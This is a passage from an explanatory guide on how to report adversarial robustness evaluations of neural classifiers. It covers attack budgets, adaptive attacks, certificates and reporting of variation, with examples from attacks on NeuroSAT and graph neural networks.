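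**Results by class and size.** Geisler and colleagues' results for two sets of formulas show why results should be reported by size. The attack reduced overall accuracy from 89.1% to 50.0% on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and from 81.1% to 39.4% on formulas with 50 to 100, similar losses of 39 and 42 points. But if the number of literals grows as in the earlier estimate, a 5% budget allows about 31 edits in an average formula of the first set and about 87 in the second. The larger formulas therefore look slightly more fragile when the attack can edit the same share of literals, but might look less fragile if it could make only the same number of edits.

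To use a reported budget, readers need to know what the attacker could see, whether the search took the whole defence into account, how many steps and restarts it used, and whether the network was retrained on the edited data. With a budget of one edge on the Squirrel dataset, the attack FGA made the defended network RUNG misclassify 1.9% of the targets without retraining (evasion) and 20.5% with retraining (poisoning). Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, and trying at least ten random starting points.

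They also recommend combining attacks input by input. If one attack flips inputs 1 to 40 out of 100 and another flips inputs 31 to 70, each alone leaves 60% accuracy. Together they flip 70 inputs, so accuracy under attack is at most 30%.

Later work has kept the emphasis on strong attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) added a test of the attack itself. The test turns the classifier into a two-class problem in which an adversarial example is known to exist, so an attack that can't find one is too weak. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the main problem with current defence evaluations is still their method, and developers should try every plausible attack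 before claiming robustness.

The evaluator should give the distribution of the random edits and the number of draws per input. When the draws are a check on the search, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 per input. Random tests can still miss rare errors. If a classifier fails once in a billion cases, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

**Certificates.** If a proof is available, certified accuracy should appear on the same graph as accuracy under attack, so that readers can see the gap between the two bounds. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the inputs tested and proves nothing about new ones.

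Results should cover several random seeds and data splits. For L¹D-RND against the GCN on Squirrel with one edge, the average misclassification rate was 24.9%, with a standard deviation of 33.1 points. Rates can't fall below zero, so a few runs with very high rates must have raised the average. The average and its spread should also be in the same units. In their main results for the GCN on Cora, Ngo and colleagues give L¹D-RND's rate as 13.20 ± 0.04, but another of their tables gives 13.20 ± 4.33. The first version reports the average as a percentage and the spread as a fraction, which makes the variation look a hundred times smaller.

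Releasing the code and the trained classifier lets others check details that the paper omits. In one re-evaluation that Carlini and colleagues cite, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing their security.

### A filled-in report for NeuroSAT

The table below applies these items to Geisler and colleagues' experiment. Their code and configurations are public, so a reader could recover some of the missing details by running the code.

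| Item | What the paper gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edits and labels | Three edit rules, with proofs that the label stays correct | – |
| Budget size | 5% of literals for SAT and DEL, 25% extra clauses for ADC | Literals per formula and edit counts (roughly 14 to 48 edits at 5%, estimated from the data generator) |
| Rounding | – | Whether a budget of half an edit allows one edit or none |
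| Accuracy curve | Satisfiable formulas: 79% without edits, below 50% at 0.2%, under 20% at 5% | An equivalent curve for unsatisfiable formulas |
| Minimum edit counts | – | Median and quartiles |
| Class and size | Separate attacks for each class, with DEL fooling the network in 30% of cases; two ranges of formula size | Results by size within each range |
| Attack | White-box evasion with L₀-PGD, 500 steps, 20 final sets of edits | Results from several starting points |
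| Check on the number of steps | DEL levels off after about 200 steps | A run with more than 500 steps |
| Random edits | One draw per formula, using the whole budget; average number of draws needed to match the attack's loss | How many searches reached the limit of 20,000 draws |
| Certificates | – | Any lower bound on the edit count |
| Variation | At least five seeds, with ± values for accuracy | Whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors |

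### Three misleading sentences, corrected

The sentence "Changing 0.2% of the literals makes NeuroSAT fail" suggests that any such change works on every formula. It is more accurate to write, "An attacker with full access to NeuroSAT, limited to changing 0.2% of the literals (about one or two edits), reduced accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to below 50%." The next sentence should add that random edits had little effect over the same range of budgets.

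In Ngo and colleagues' evasion tests on three citation graphs, seven one-edge attacks that were not adapted to GNNGuard made it misclassify an average of 5% of the selected targets. GNNGuard had classified all the selected targets correctly before the attacks. Summarizing this result as "GNNGuard withstands 95% of one-edge attacks" would turn an average over particular attacks into a general guarantee.

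In the earlier example with a limit of ten edits, the statement "Flipping a prediction takes three edits on average" leaves out the 40 inputs on which the attack failed. The corrected version is: "The attack flipped 60 of 100 correct predictions within ten edits. The median number of edits needed was six, counting failures as more than ten."
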